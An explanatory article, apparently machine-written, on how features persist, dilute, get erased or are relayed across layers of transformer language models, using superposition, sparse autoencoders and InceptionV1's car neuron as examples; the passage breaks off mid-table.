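# How concepts split and partly carry over between layers in transformer language models

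## What are features, layers and the residual stream?

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of one. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (hundreds in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. As a token's vector moves through the layers, it gains information that the token alone does not carry, such as the fact that the passage is about a car.

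Mechanistic interpretability is the study of these internal computations, and much of it focuses on what a model represents at one chosen layer. It is harder to tell what happens to that information in later layers. Ten layers later, the model may still represent the car, may represent only part of it, mixed with other information, or may represent it as several narrower properties. Understanding any of these outcomes requires knowing how a layer passes on its results.

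### Inside one layer

A layer consists of an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between token positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes attention as a set of heads that work independently and in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get a "value" for that position. It then takes a weighted average of the values at the current and earlier positions, multiplies that average by a second matrix, and adds the result to the vector at the current position.

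The head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can read from, and a close match between the query and a key gives that key's position a large weight. In the sentence "The Ferrari would not start, so she pushed it," a head that puts most of its weight on "Ferrari" when processing "it" will copy some of the information in the vector at "Ferrari" into the vector at "it". One set of matrices determines which positions the head reads from, and another determines what it copies.

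The MLP works at one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the MLP's output as a sum over neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming vector, entry by entry, with its own input weights and adds up the products. A non-linear function turns the total into the neuron's activation, which scales a fixed output vector. The MLP adds up these scaled vectors, many of which are close to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rough division of labour in which attention primarily routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts.

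### The running sum

Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. Write hₖ for the stream after layer k, aₖ for what the attention block of that layer adds and mₖ for what its MLP adds. Then

h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ

hₖ = h′ₖ + mₖ

The attention block computes aₖ from the streams as they stood before the layer, and the MLP computes mₖ from h′ₖ, with the attention output already in it. Applying the two lines again and again, from the first layer to the last of n layers, gives

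hₙ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

Here h₀ is the embedding, the vector the model looks up for the token. A final matrix turns hₙ into a score for every possible next token. Interpretability researchers say that a block "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and "writes" to it when it adds its output. The stream itself does no computation. Layer 3's output is still a term in the sum at layer 30, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the information persists unless another layer actively deletes it.

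The equation leaves out normalisation, the rescaling the model applies to the stream before a block reads it. For a fixed input, Barez and colleagues treat this as little more than multiplication by a single number. The old terms keep their proportions to one another, but each may come to contribute less. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), a paper on alternatives to the plain sum, points out that the stream also grows with depth, so each new update is smaller relative to the total.

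Not all transformers use the plain sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes two alternatives. In Attention Residuals, the model weights the stored outputs of earlier blocks according to their content. Hyper-Connections keep several parallel streams for each token and mix them with learned weights. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models have adopted a simplified form of Hyper-Connections without the mixing. When a model reweights or mixes earlier outputs, one of them can fade even if no later layer has written anything to cancel it.

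### Features as directions

The separate coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. One could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions. In Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), *Toy Models of Superposition*, an activation (the vector that a model computes at some point for some input) is a weighted sum

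h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

in which every w is the direction of one feature, a property that the model represents, and the x in front of it is the strength with which that feature is present.

We can estimate a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that the stream has only two dimensions, that the direction for "car" is (1, 0) and that the direction for "French text" is (0.28, 0.96). Both have length 1. An English passage with car strength 3 gives the activation (3, 0), and its dot product with the car direction is 3 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 3. If the passage is instead in French, with French-text strength 2, the activation is 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.28, 0.96) = (3.56, 1.92), and the same dot product gives 3.56. The extra 0.56 appears because the two directions are not perpendicular, so a French passage with the same French-text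 strength and no car in it would still score 0.56.

The surplus, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call cross-talk in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, comes from the overlap between the two directions. In this small case, we can remove it by reading with the vector (1, −0.29), which is at a right angle to the French direction, up to rounding. This returns 3 for both car passages and 0 for the cheese passage. So the best vector for reading a feature may differ from the one along which the model stores it.

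The idea that features are directions is a hypothesis, and the meaning of "feature" is unsettled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word used for several kinds of object inside a model. Barez and colleagues define a feature more loosely, as a geometric structure whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so a feature could also be a curve or a surface. For example, Shi and colleagues describe how some models seem to place days and months on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace, although several correlated one-dimensional features pressed together could also produce a circle.

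Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only way the model represents refusal, which may be spread over several layers and components. Similarly, a "car direction" at layer 10 may not be the model's only representation of cars.

### More features than dimensions

The fix in the French example works because there is only one other direction to avoid. In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can all be perpendicular to one another, and a language model could benefit from more. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers have the same number.

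In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions or neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in very small networks, including one trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often active, but when each was rarely active, it stored additional features along overlapping directions, which caused some interference.

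Shi and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −½. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A rectifier (ReLU), which sets negative numbers to zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, recovering the original strengths exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is active. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as the features seldom occur together.

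The non-linear step can greatly improve how well features are recovered. When two rare features lie at opposite ends of a single axis, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but no linear readout explains more than half the variance of either. A weak linear readout is therefore poor evidence that a feature is absent.

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Some neurons respond to only one concept, such as the car detectors in vision models, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues thought these were rare in large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions are still perpendicular.

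### Sparse autoencoders, and what a latent is

If neurons are the wrong unit, one needs another way to find the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, without labels. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it by two equations, here with simpler letters:

z = σ(Eh + b)

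ĥ = Dz + c

The first line encodes. E is a matrix with one row for each entry of the dictionary, and the dictionary has far more entries than h has dimensions. Each row is an encoder vector: its dot product with the activation h, plus an offset from b, goes through the function σ, which sets most results to zero. The second line decodes. Each column of D is a decoder vector, and the reconstruction ĥ is the sum of these columns, weighted by the few non-zero entries of z, plus a constant c. Training minimises

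‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets their relative weight. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the entries instead of the number used. The encoder and decoder vectors may differ, for the reason given in the French example.

One unit of such a dictionary, with its encoder vector, its decoder vector and its entry in z, is a latent. Older papers say "feature" for this too. Lieberum and colleagues chose the separate word to keep what the SAE learns apart from what the language model is supposed to represent, and the distinction is worth holding on to. Three things are in play when somebody claims to have found "the car feature":

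- The concept is a property that a person can name, such as "this text is about a car". (Barez and colleagues use the word more widely and admit concepts for which people have no name.)
- The feature belongs to the model. There may be one for cars, or none, or one for vehicles and another for things with owners.
- The latent belongs to the measuring tool. It may match a feature, cover only part of one, or blend two.

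Latents do seem to be better units than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 randomly chosen latents with 100 randomly chosen MLP neurons. Another language model wrote explanations of them and used the explanations to predict their activations. By this test, the latents were significantly more interpretable on average, but the result doesn't show whether latents are the model's own units. The reconstruction also misses 1 to 15 per cent of the variance, according to a measurement cited by Ferrando and colleagues. They also cite a finding that these errors shift the model's predictions far more than random noise does.

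The Gemma Scope project trained more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total. Lieberum and colleagues expected many of these latents to overlap. Each SAE has its own dictionary for one place in the model, so latent 500 at layer 10 has no particular relation to latent 500 at layer 11. To follow a concept into later layers, researchers first have to match latents across SAEs.

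### Asking about a later layer

Three other tools are common in this research. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on labelled activations to detect a chosen concept. In ablation, researchers remove a component's output, usually by replacing it with zero or an average, to see how the model's prediction changes. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a different text. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, patching one MLP output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France".

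With these in hand, the loose question of whether the car "is still there" at layer 20 comes apart into four.

1. **Is it present?** It is, in the weakest sense, if some readout of the layer-20 activation predicts the concept better than one could without looking at the activation. This alone does not tell whether layer 20 inherited the information or a layer in between worked it out again.
2. **Does it have the same direction?** The layer-10 car vector may still read the concept at layer 20, or only a newly trained one may do so. In the second case the concept is present and its direction has changed.
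3. **Is it one unit or several?** A single latent at layer 10 may correspond to three at layer 20. The model may have divided the feature, or the second SAE may have divided it.
4. **Do later layers use it?** Only an intervention can settle this. Ferrando and colleagues are explicit that an accurate probe shows a correlation between activation and label, and gives no evidence that the model relies on what the probe reads.

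Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Shi and colleagues, who grade claims about features on a similar scale, note that a feature's value can be readable even when its direction cannot be determined. A later layer can also use a feature that is too faint or too entangled for a chosen readout to recover accurately.

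## What happened to the car detector in an image classifier?

A well-known case of a concept spreading out between two layers comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each of its neurons applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read the weights between its neurons to work out what each layer computes from the one before.

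### From one car neuron to several dog neurons

One neuron in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of the network, detects cars. It responds when the patch of the image it covers has wheels at the bottom and windows at the top.

The car neuron feeds into a number of neurons in the next layer, mixed4d, that seem mainly to detect dogs, rather than into another car neuron. InceptionV1 has many dog detectors because it must distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog in ImageNet. *Feature Visualization*, a catalogue of what activates the network's neurons, shows many wheel detectors in mixed4c and dog snouts in mixed4d.

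Olah and colleagues think this arrangement, which they called superposition, saves neurons for more important tasks. The network stores the car without giving it a neuron of its own, and a later layer can still recover the dog feature accurately as long as cars and dogs do not occur together. The researchers also saw superposition as a clue to why polysemantic neurons exist. The layer mixed4c separates cars from dogs and the network mixes them afterwards, so a neuron that responds to both does not result from a failure to separate them.

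There is less evidence for this circuit than its fame suggests. For InceptionV1's curve detectors, Olah and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence, including synthetic test images and a set of handwritten weights that largely reproduces the neurons' behaviour. For the car detector, they describe the connections between layers but do not report removing the neuron to see what changes, or testing how well a later layer can recover the car. In the next layer, mixed4e, one neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, but they do not trace it back to the car detector.

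Mixed4d may still have a clean car direction, even though it has no pure car neuron. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that can't be seen by examining neurons one at a time. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on mixed4a to mixed4e, which include both layers of the car circuit, but did not revisit the car neuron.

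### How dog neurons could store a car

Made-up numbers show how the arrangement could work and when it would fail. Suppose a car adds 0.25 to each of 16 dog neurons, and a fully active dog neuron has the value 1. A neuron in the next layer detects the car by multiplying each of the 16 values by 0.25 and adding the results.

| What is in the picture | Sum of the 16 neurons | Car readout |
|---|---|---|
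| A car | 4 | 1 |
| A dog that fully activates one neuron | 1 | 0.25 |
| A dog that fully activates four neurons | 4 | 1 |
| A dog that fully activates five neurons | 5 | 1.25 |
| A car, and a dog that fully activates one neuron | 5 | 1.25 |

The readout works well if dogs activate one neuron at a time. The car's pattern is a vector of length 1 with 16 entries of 0.25, so it overlaps with each dog neuron by only 0.25. If the pattern were spread over 100 neurons, with 0.1 on each, the overlap would fall to 0.1. But a dog that activates five of the 16 neurons causes a false alarm, because its reading is higher than a real car's.

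A threshold removes only small errors. In their toy models of superposition, Elhage and colleagues found that networks learn a negative bias, which discards small amounts of interference. If the readout neuron subtracts 0.25 and sets negative results to zero, a single dog neuron no longer produces any output. But five dog neurons together still give 1, which is more than the 0.75 a car now gives.

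A dog alone can cause the false alarm, since one dog may well activate five dog neurons. So it isn't enough that cars and dogs rarely occur together. The readout also needs a way to discount dogs. Suppose it has a weight of −2.5 from another neuron whose value is 1 when there is a dog and 0 otherwise. A dog that activates five of the 16 neurons now gives 1.25 − 2.5, which the rectifier turns into 0, and a car alone still gives 1. A photograph of the same dog in a car gives 1 + 1.25 − 2.5 = −0.25, so the network misses the car. With this correction, the errors fall on pictures that contain both, and these are rare under the condition that Olah and colleagues give.

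Elhage and colleagues found a related arrangement in a small network that they trained to compute absolute values. One neuron stored two features with unequal weights, and another inhibited the output where the overlap would have caused the largest error. In toy networks that they trained on features that never occur together, interference tended to be between those features. When features tended to occur together, the networks represented them at right angles if there were enough dimensions. Cars and dogs in ImageNet resemble the features that never occur together, though the toy networks are far simpler than InceptionV1.

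This kind of storage is easy to overlook. In the example, a car never raises a dog neuron above 0.25, so a researcher who looked only at the pictures that activate the neuron most would see only dogs. In many neurons in the toy networks, one main feature likewise produced the strongest activations and a mixture of features produced the weaker ones.

### Networks with and without residual connections

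InceptionV1 has no residual stream, as Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, points out. This limits what the car circuit can tell us about language models. In simplified form, a layer of InceptionV1 computes

xₖ₊₁ = ReLU(Wxₖ)

where xₖ is the output of the layer before and W holds the weights. The car neuron can influence the next layer only through its entries in W. If those are all zero, its signal is gone, and later layers could at best rebuild the car from other features, such as wheels. In a transformer, residual connections carry the running total past each block, so a layer could ignore the car entirely without losing it.

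Car information is present in mixed4d because the network has weights that put it there. In a language model, a trace of "car" in layer 20 may remain only because nothing has removed it, so it is weaker evidence that the model uses it.

A network without residual connections can still keep a feature for several layers if each layer recomputes it. Bozoukov found very similar features in mixed4b and mixed4c and suggested that something like a copying mechanism links them, though the paper does not isolate one. Bozoukov also traced a short chain of features by removing activations in one layer and looking for the largest change in the next. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b lead to a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which leads to separate features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d.

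A more direct test is to remove the residual connections. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, did this with vision transformers, which process image patches almost exactly as a language model processes tokens. They compared two layers by recording how similar every pair of images was in each layer, then measuring how well the two sets of similarities agreed. In ordinary vision transformers, early and late layers were much alike. When the researchers trained new models without the residual connections in a single block, the layers before that block had very little in common with the layers after it.

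The models without residual connections in a middle block lost only 4 per cent in performance. Presumably the block had learned to pass on what the later layers needed, as every layer of InceptionV1 has to, but in a different form.

Rotating all of a layer's activations doesn't change the score on the measure that Raghu and colleagues used, so a high score doesn't mean that features keep their directions. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) compares neighbouring transformer layers by cosine similarity, which a rotation would change, and finds that it is high for most inputs. A rotation of all the activations between layers is therefore unlikely. But both measures compare whole activations, so a single feature such as "car" could change direction or disappear with little effect on either.

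Residual connections don't guarantee that a feature survives, either. Longon studied ResNet18, an image classifier that has them, one channel at a time. (A channel is a neuron's set of activations across all positions in the image.) For each channel, Longon generated one image that strongly activates what comes in from the previous block and another that strongly activates what the current block adds. The ratio of the channel's final responses to the two images,

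M = response to the incoming feature's image / response to the added feature's image

is well above 1 if the old feature passes through, near 1 if the two mix, and well below 1 if the new feature takes over.

Longon found all three outcomes. The block's own weights tended to be small where the old feature passed through. New features dominated in the last block and in the blocks that shrink the image, where the old activation has to go through a convolution before the addition. How the network suppresses the old feature remains unclear. In one block, the added output tended to fall as the incoming feature grew stronger, as it would if the block were cancelling that feature, but two other blocks did not show this pattern.

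Transformers appear to rely on their residual connections more than ResNets do. Raghu and colleagues divided the size of what the connection carries by the size of what each block adds, and the ratio was higher in vision transformers than in a ResNet throughout the network.

### Spread-out features in language-model neurons

Features also overlap in language models, at least at the level of neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for this overlap in seven models from the openly available Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on the activations of MLP neurons, limiting each probe to a small number of neurons, k. If a probe works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature, but if it needs several neurons, the feature may be spread across them.

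The clearest example from Gurnee and colleagues is the phrase "social security", which the models read as two tokens. Three neurons in the same early layer respond to the phrase but mostly not to either word in other combinations. Each also responds to many unrelated phrases, some of which activate it more strongly. These unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition across neurons in a real language model, and they give similar examples for 20 other compound words.

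Phrases suit this kind of storage for the same reason cars and dogs do. Only one two-token phrase can end at any token, so "social security" and "prime factors" never both use the same neurons at the same position.

The evidence about the rest of the model is less direct. In toy models, neurons that store many features this way have large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the MLP layers. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem to respond to a single context, such as French text or Go code. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's prediction error on French text by 8 per cent on average and hardly affected other text. In the largest model, removing a single neuron raised the error by only 0.2 per cent. The researchers stress that it is hard to prove a neuron responds to only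 one thing, since it may also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

A probe may need several neurons even when there is no superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of an athlete feature, which a model could represent with separate neurons for different sports. A probe would need all of them, but only one would be active for any given athlete. In superposition, several neurons respond together, as they do for "social security". Similarly, if a probe for vehicles needed four neurons, the model might have spread one feature over them, or it might have one neuron each for cars, lorries, buses and trains.

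The examples of features spread across neurons in early layers are phrases, while the examples of features with single neurons in later layers are contexts. The results therefore do not show the car circuit in reverse, because no feature in them is first spread out and later gathered into one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues write that models almost certainly use superposition across several layers, "a subtlety which we blissfully ignore". The neurons they studied are inside the MLPs, so the results also do not cover what stays in the residual stream.

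Later work has largely moved from neurons to sparse dictionaries. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a transformer with only one layer, so they could not look for those features in a later layer.

None of these studies follows "car" layer by layer through a language model. Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 features in ten groups, including languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people, but none of the groups was for everyday objects. The finding that the car feature reappears among dog neurons comes from one pair of layers in InceptionV1.

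## Why would a trace of an earlier feature remain in later layers?

Suppose layer 10 of a language model detects that a passage is about a car and adds 3c to the residual stream, where c is a vector of length 1. At layer 20, a researcher takes the dot product of the stream with c, or trains a new probe, and finds some evidence that the passage is about a car.

A trace of the car feature could appear to remain in later layers for at least seven reasons. In some cases, a later layer has acted on the feature. In others, later layers have left it unchanged, or the researcher has detected something else. Several of these explanations can apply to one feature at the same time, and a positive reading at layer 20 is consistent with nearly all of them.

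### Passive persistence

Because the stream is a sum, the reading at layer 20 is the reading at layer 10 plus whatever the layers in between have added along c:

c·h₂₀ = c·h₁₀ + c·(a₁₁ + m₁₁ + … + a₂₀ + m₂₀)

If the second term is zero, the reading is still 3. This happens whenever the later layers all write in directions orthogonal to the feature's, so none of them has to use or copy the feature for it to remain.

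The second term will rarely be exactly zero, because in superposition the features that later layers write overlap slightly with c. The reading should therefore fluctuate around 3, with no trend from layer to layer. If the researcher subtracts 3c right after layer 10 and lets the model continue, the reading should fluctuate around zero.

Analyzing each layer separately counts a persistent feature again in every layer where it appears. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which two features persist through five layers and MLPs combine them into a third. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer would yield 13 features, although the model has only three.

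This explanation assumes that layer outputs are simply added together. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) proposes a design in which each layer reweights the outputs of earlier layers. Layer 10's output could then have a weight of 0.02 at layer 15 and 0.3 at layer 20, so the car feature would fade and then return without any layer having written it again. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), Kimi K3 uses this design and groups its 93 layers into eight blocks. Outputs are still simply added within a block, so a feature could persist passively there but not from one block to the next.

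### Dilution

A feature can keep its length and still matter less, because every block normalises the stream before using it. In standard layer normalisation, as Ferrando and colleagues describe it, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This gives a vector of length √d, where d is the number of dimensions. The model then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Many recent models use a simpler version that skips the subtraction.

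So a block does not receive the car feature at its full length. It receives the feature's share of the stream, which is its length divided by the norm (the length of the whole stream vector). In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, the normalised vector has length 64. Leaving out the mean and the learned scale, the car feature fares like this:

| | Length of car feature | Norm of stream | Share | Length after normalisation |
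|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 3 | 10 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| Layer 20, if the norm has tripled | 3 | 30 | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Layer 20, if a later layer has also erased half | 1.5 | 30 | 0.05 | 3.2 |

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that, in models that normalise this way, the computation depends far more on the stream's direction than on its scale. The feature's share of the stream is therefore a better guide than its length to what a later layer can detect. A dot product with the raw stream shows no dilution, since the reading is 3 at both layers, but the reading falls by two thirds if the stream is normalised first. Two studies could easily disagree about whether a feature has faded just because one normalised the stream and the other didn't.

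Dilution alone does not destroy information. A neuron in layer 20 could make up for the smaller share by having input weights along c that are three times as large, but this would also triple its response to every other feature that overlaps with those weights. *Attention Residuals* describes early-layer information as buried and impossible to retrieve selectively, which seems too strong for a feature with its own direction. The description is true of a layer's output as a whole, because a later layer in an ordinary transformer cannot give more weight to everything that layer 10 wrote.

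Normalisation also links otherwise unrelated features. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) argues that normalising before each block makes separate subspaces interfere unless the model learns a strict geometric structure. In the example, if the car feature is at a right angle to the rest of the stream, deleting it at layer 10 reduces the norm from 10 to √(100 − 9) ≈ 9.54, which raises the share of every other feature by about 5 per cent. At a norm of 30, the same deletion raises the other shares by only 0.5 per cent. Removing a large feature early on may therefore change the output a little even if no later layer uses that feature.

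### How fast the stream grows

If a layer adds u to a stream h, the new norm follows from

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖u‖² + 2h·u

When u is perpendicular to h, the last term vanishes and the norm grows slowly. A hundred mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 10, compared with 100 if they all pointed the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that the norm tends to grow whenever the updates have an appreciable component along the existing stream, and that early in training it can grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The norm can shrink only if a layer's update points partly in the opposite direction to the existing stream.

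In trained models, the norm often grows faster, by a roughly constant percentage per layer. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, it grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41, becoming nearly five times as large. To produce that growth, a layer's output must be about 30 per cent as long as the stream if the two are perpendicular, but only 4.5 per cent as long if they point the same way. In either case, later outputs must be longer than earlier ones.

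*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured the growth in three other models. The last column below shows how many layers a feature's share would take to fall to a third, calculated from each rate.

| Model | Growth in norm per layer | Layers needed to triple |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.7% | 15 |
| GPT-2 small | 11.1% | 10 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.6% | 4 |

In the car example, the norm triples in ten layers, which is close to its growth in GPT-2 small. The growth rate given for Qwen3-8B-Base cannot hold across all 36 layers of the model, because the total growth over the layers analysed was only 4.4-fold, which would take about five layers at that rate.

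Estimates of the total growth vary even more, depending on which layers are counted. *LayerRoPE* (2026) says that the norm often grows by several orders of magnitude from the input embeddings to the final layers. This range includes the first and last few layers, which the GPT-2 XL figure leaves out. The growth also depends on how the model is trained. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that the norms in ordinary models with 1.3 billion parameters quickly began to grow exponentially with depth during the first 20,000 training steps. Phasing in the contributions of deeper layers more gradually made the growth gentler and closer to linear.

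The stream does not necessarily grow evenly across the layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured the stream of Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school maths problems. Its norm grew rapidly, while the outputs of individual blocks grew more slowly. Relative to the stream, the layers' contributions were fairly constant in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. A feature written early would therefore lose much of its share of the stream in the first half, and comparatively little in most of the second half.

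The term "dilution" can be confusing because researchers also use it for the weakening contribution of deeper layers, as *DepthBench* (2026) does. The two effects work against each other, because a layer that adds little to a large residual stream only slightly reduces the share held by earlier features.

Outputs from much earlier layers seem to be useful when a model can select among them. In *Attention Residuals*, a 16-block model had a prediction error (validation loss) of 1.737 when each layer could select from all earlier outputs, against 1.766 for an ordinary transformer, which adds them together. When each layer could select only from the last eight outputs and the embedding, the error was 1.764, hardly better than the ordinary transformer's. But these models were trained with selection from the start, and an ordinary transformer may make much less use of its early layers' outputs,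 even if it could read the diluted features.

### Incomplete erasure

A later layer may write the negative of the car feature but cancel only part of the feature. *Gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, a guide to how transformers work, describes neurons that seem to write such negatives because their input weights point almost exactly opposite to their output weights, so they add the negative of a direction whenever it is present in the stream. Some attention heads seem to do the same to information about the current token. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) reports heads in a small transformer that consistently remove what an earlier head wrote.

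There is a good reason to expect leftovers. An erasing neuron reads the normalised stream, so it detects the car's share, but what it has to cancel is the car's length. Take a neuron that multiplies the share by 10 and writes the result along −c. At a token where the norm is 10, the share is 0.3 and the neuron writes −3c, which is exactly right. At other tokens, it gets the amount wrong:

| Norm at the token | Share of a car feature of length 3 | Neuron writes | What remains |
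|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.4 | −4c | −1c |
| 10 | 0.3 | −3c | 0 |
| 15 | 0.2 | −2c | 1c |

*Scaling Adaptive Depth* makes the same point about layers in general: a layer can match the norm only on average, and will overshoot or undershoot at tokens where the norm is unusual. An erased feature could therefore leave a trace that is positive at some tokens and negative at others, and so cancels out on average.

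The eraser may also be slightly off target. Suppose it writes a vector of length 3 whose direction has a dot product of −0.9 with c. The component along c then falls from 3 to 0.3, but the sum of the two vectors still has length 3 × √(2 − 1.8) ≈ 1.34, most of it perpendicular to c. A new probe could detect this remainder even though the reading along the old car vector is close to zero.

An experiment can distinguish partial erasure from passive persistence. Suppose a layer erases half of the car feature by writing −1.5c, which lowers the reading at layer 20 from 3 to 1.5. The researcher deletes the car feature right after layer 10 and reruns the model, holding the erasing layer's output at its value from the normal run. That layer still writes −1.5c, but there is no car feature left to cancel, so the reading becomes −1.5. Under passive persistence, no layer writes −1.5c, so the reading is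 zero.

Csordás and colleagues use an indicator that takes less computation, the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the residual stream. They take a negative value as a sign that the layer erases features, a positive value as a sign that it strengthens existing ones, and a value near zero as a sign that it adds new ones. They note that this interpretation is valid only if features are at right angles, which superposition contradicts, and that new features do not show up if the same layer also erases or strengthens old ones. For a single feature, the dot product of the layer's output with c is a better measure, although an output that happens to overlap with −c would also look like erasure.

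### Relay onto a new direction

A layer can also copy the car feature to another direction in the stream. If an MLP neuron in layer 14 has input weights along c and output weights along a different direction w, the stream after layer 14 represents the car along both c and w. If another neuron erases the original along c, only the copy remains, and the fixed readout along c no longer detects the car, although the model still represents it as clearly as before.

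Lindsey and colleagues suspect that MLPs commonly pass on features essentially unchanged but along a different axis. In preliminary experiments, they compared the directions of features before an MLP with the directions in its output, and many features appeared to follow this pattern. This would be one way for a feature's direction to change gradually through the layers.

Attention heads can also relay features, including from one token to another. When a head copies information from "Ferrari" to "it", its matrices transform the vector, so the feature for the car usually has a different direction at "it". A researcher who examines only the residual stream at "it" would see the feature appear with no precursor in earlier layers.

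If the old vector fails at layer 20 and a new probe succeeds, layer 14 may have relayed the car from the earlier representation, or it may have computed it afresh from other information, such as the words "engine" and "garage". To test whether the later version depends on the original, one can delete the car along c right after layer 10, which should remove a relayed copy but not a freshly computed one. Deleting it along c at layer 16, after the relay has taken place, should leave the copy intact.

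### Repeated writing and cross-layer superposition

Several layers may each help detect the car, though the example so far has used only layer 10. In one version of this, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition, neurons in several layers jointly represent a feature.

It sounds odd, since layers run one after another. The residual stream makes it more natural. Leaving out attention, the stream after two MLPs is

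h₁₂ = h₁₀ + m₁₁(h₁₀) + m₁₂(h₁₀ + m₁₁(h₁₀))

where the brackets show what each MLP reads. If the output of layer 11 makes little difference to what layer 12 computes, the last term is close to m₁₂(h₁₀). Both MLPs then effectively read the same input and add up their results, just as a single MLP with twice as many neurons would. A feature could be spread over neurons in both layers for the same reason that "social security" is spread over three neurons in one, and each of those neurons could also serve other features. Lindsey and colleagues think this is especially natural if a model has more layers than a computation has steps.

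Some evidence suggests that large models have more layers than they need. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on what later layers computed, even though layers in that half mattered for the prediction. They also trained linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. These results would be expected if neighbouring layers often work in parallel, but they do not show that those layers share features.

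Layers can also write the same feature repeatedly without working in parallel. Layer 10 could detect the car on its own and write it weakly, and layer 11 could read the result and amplify it. Suppose that each layer adds 1.5c. The reading rises from 1.5 to 3 in both cases, so a feature that builds up gradually could be either, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. Deleting the car between the two layers would tell them apart:

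| | Layer 10 adds | Layer 11 adds | Reading after layer 11 | Reading if one deletes the car after layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers work in parallel | 1.5c | 1.5c | 3 | 1.5 |
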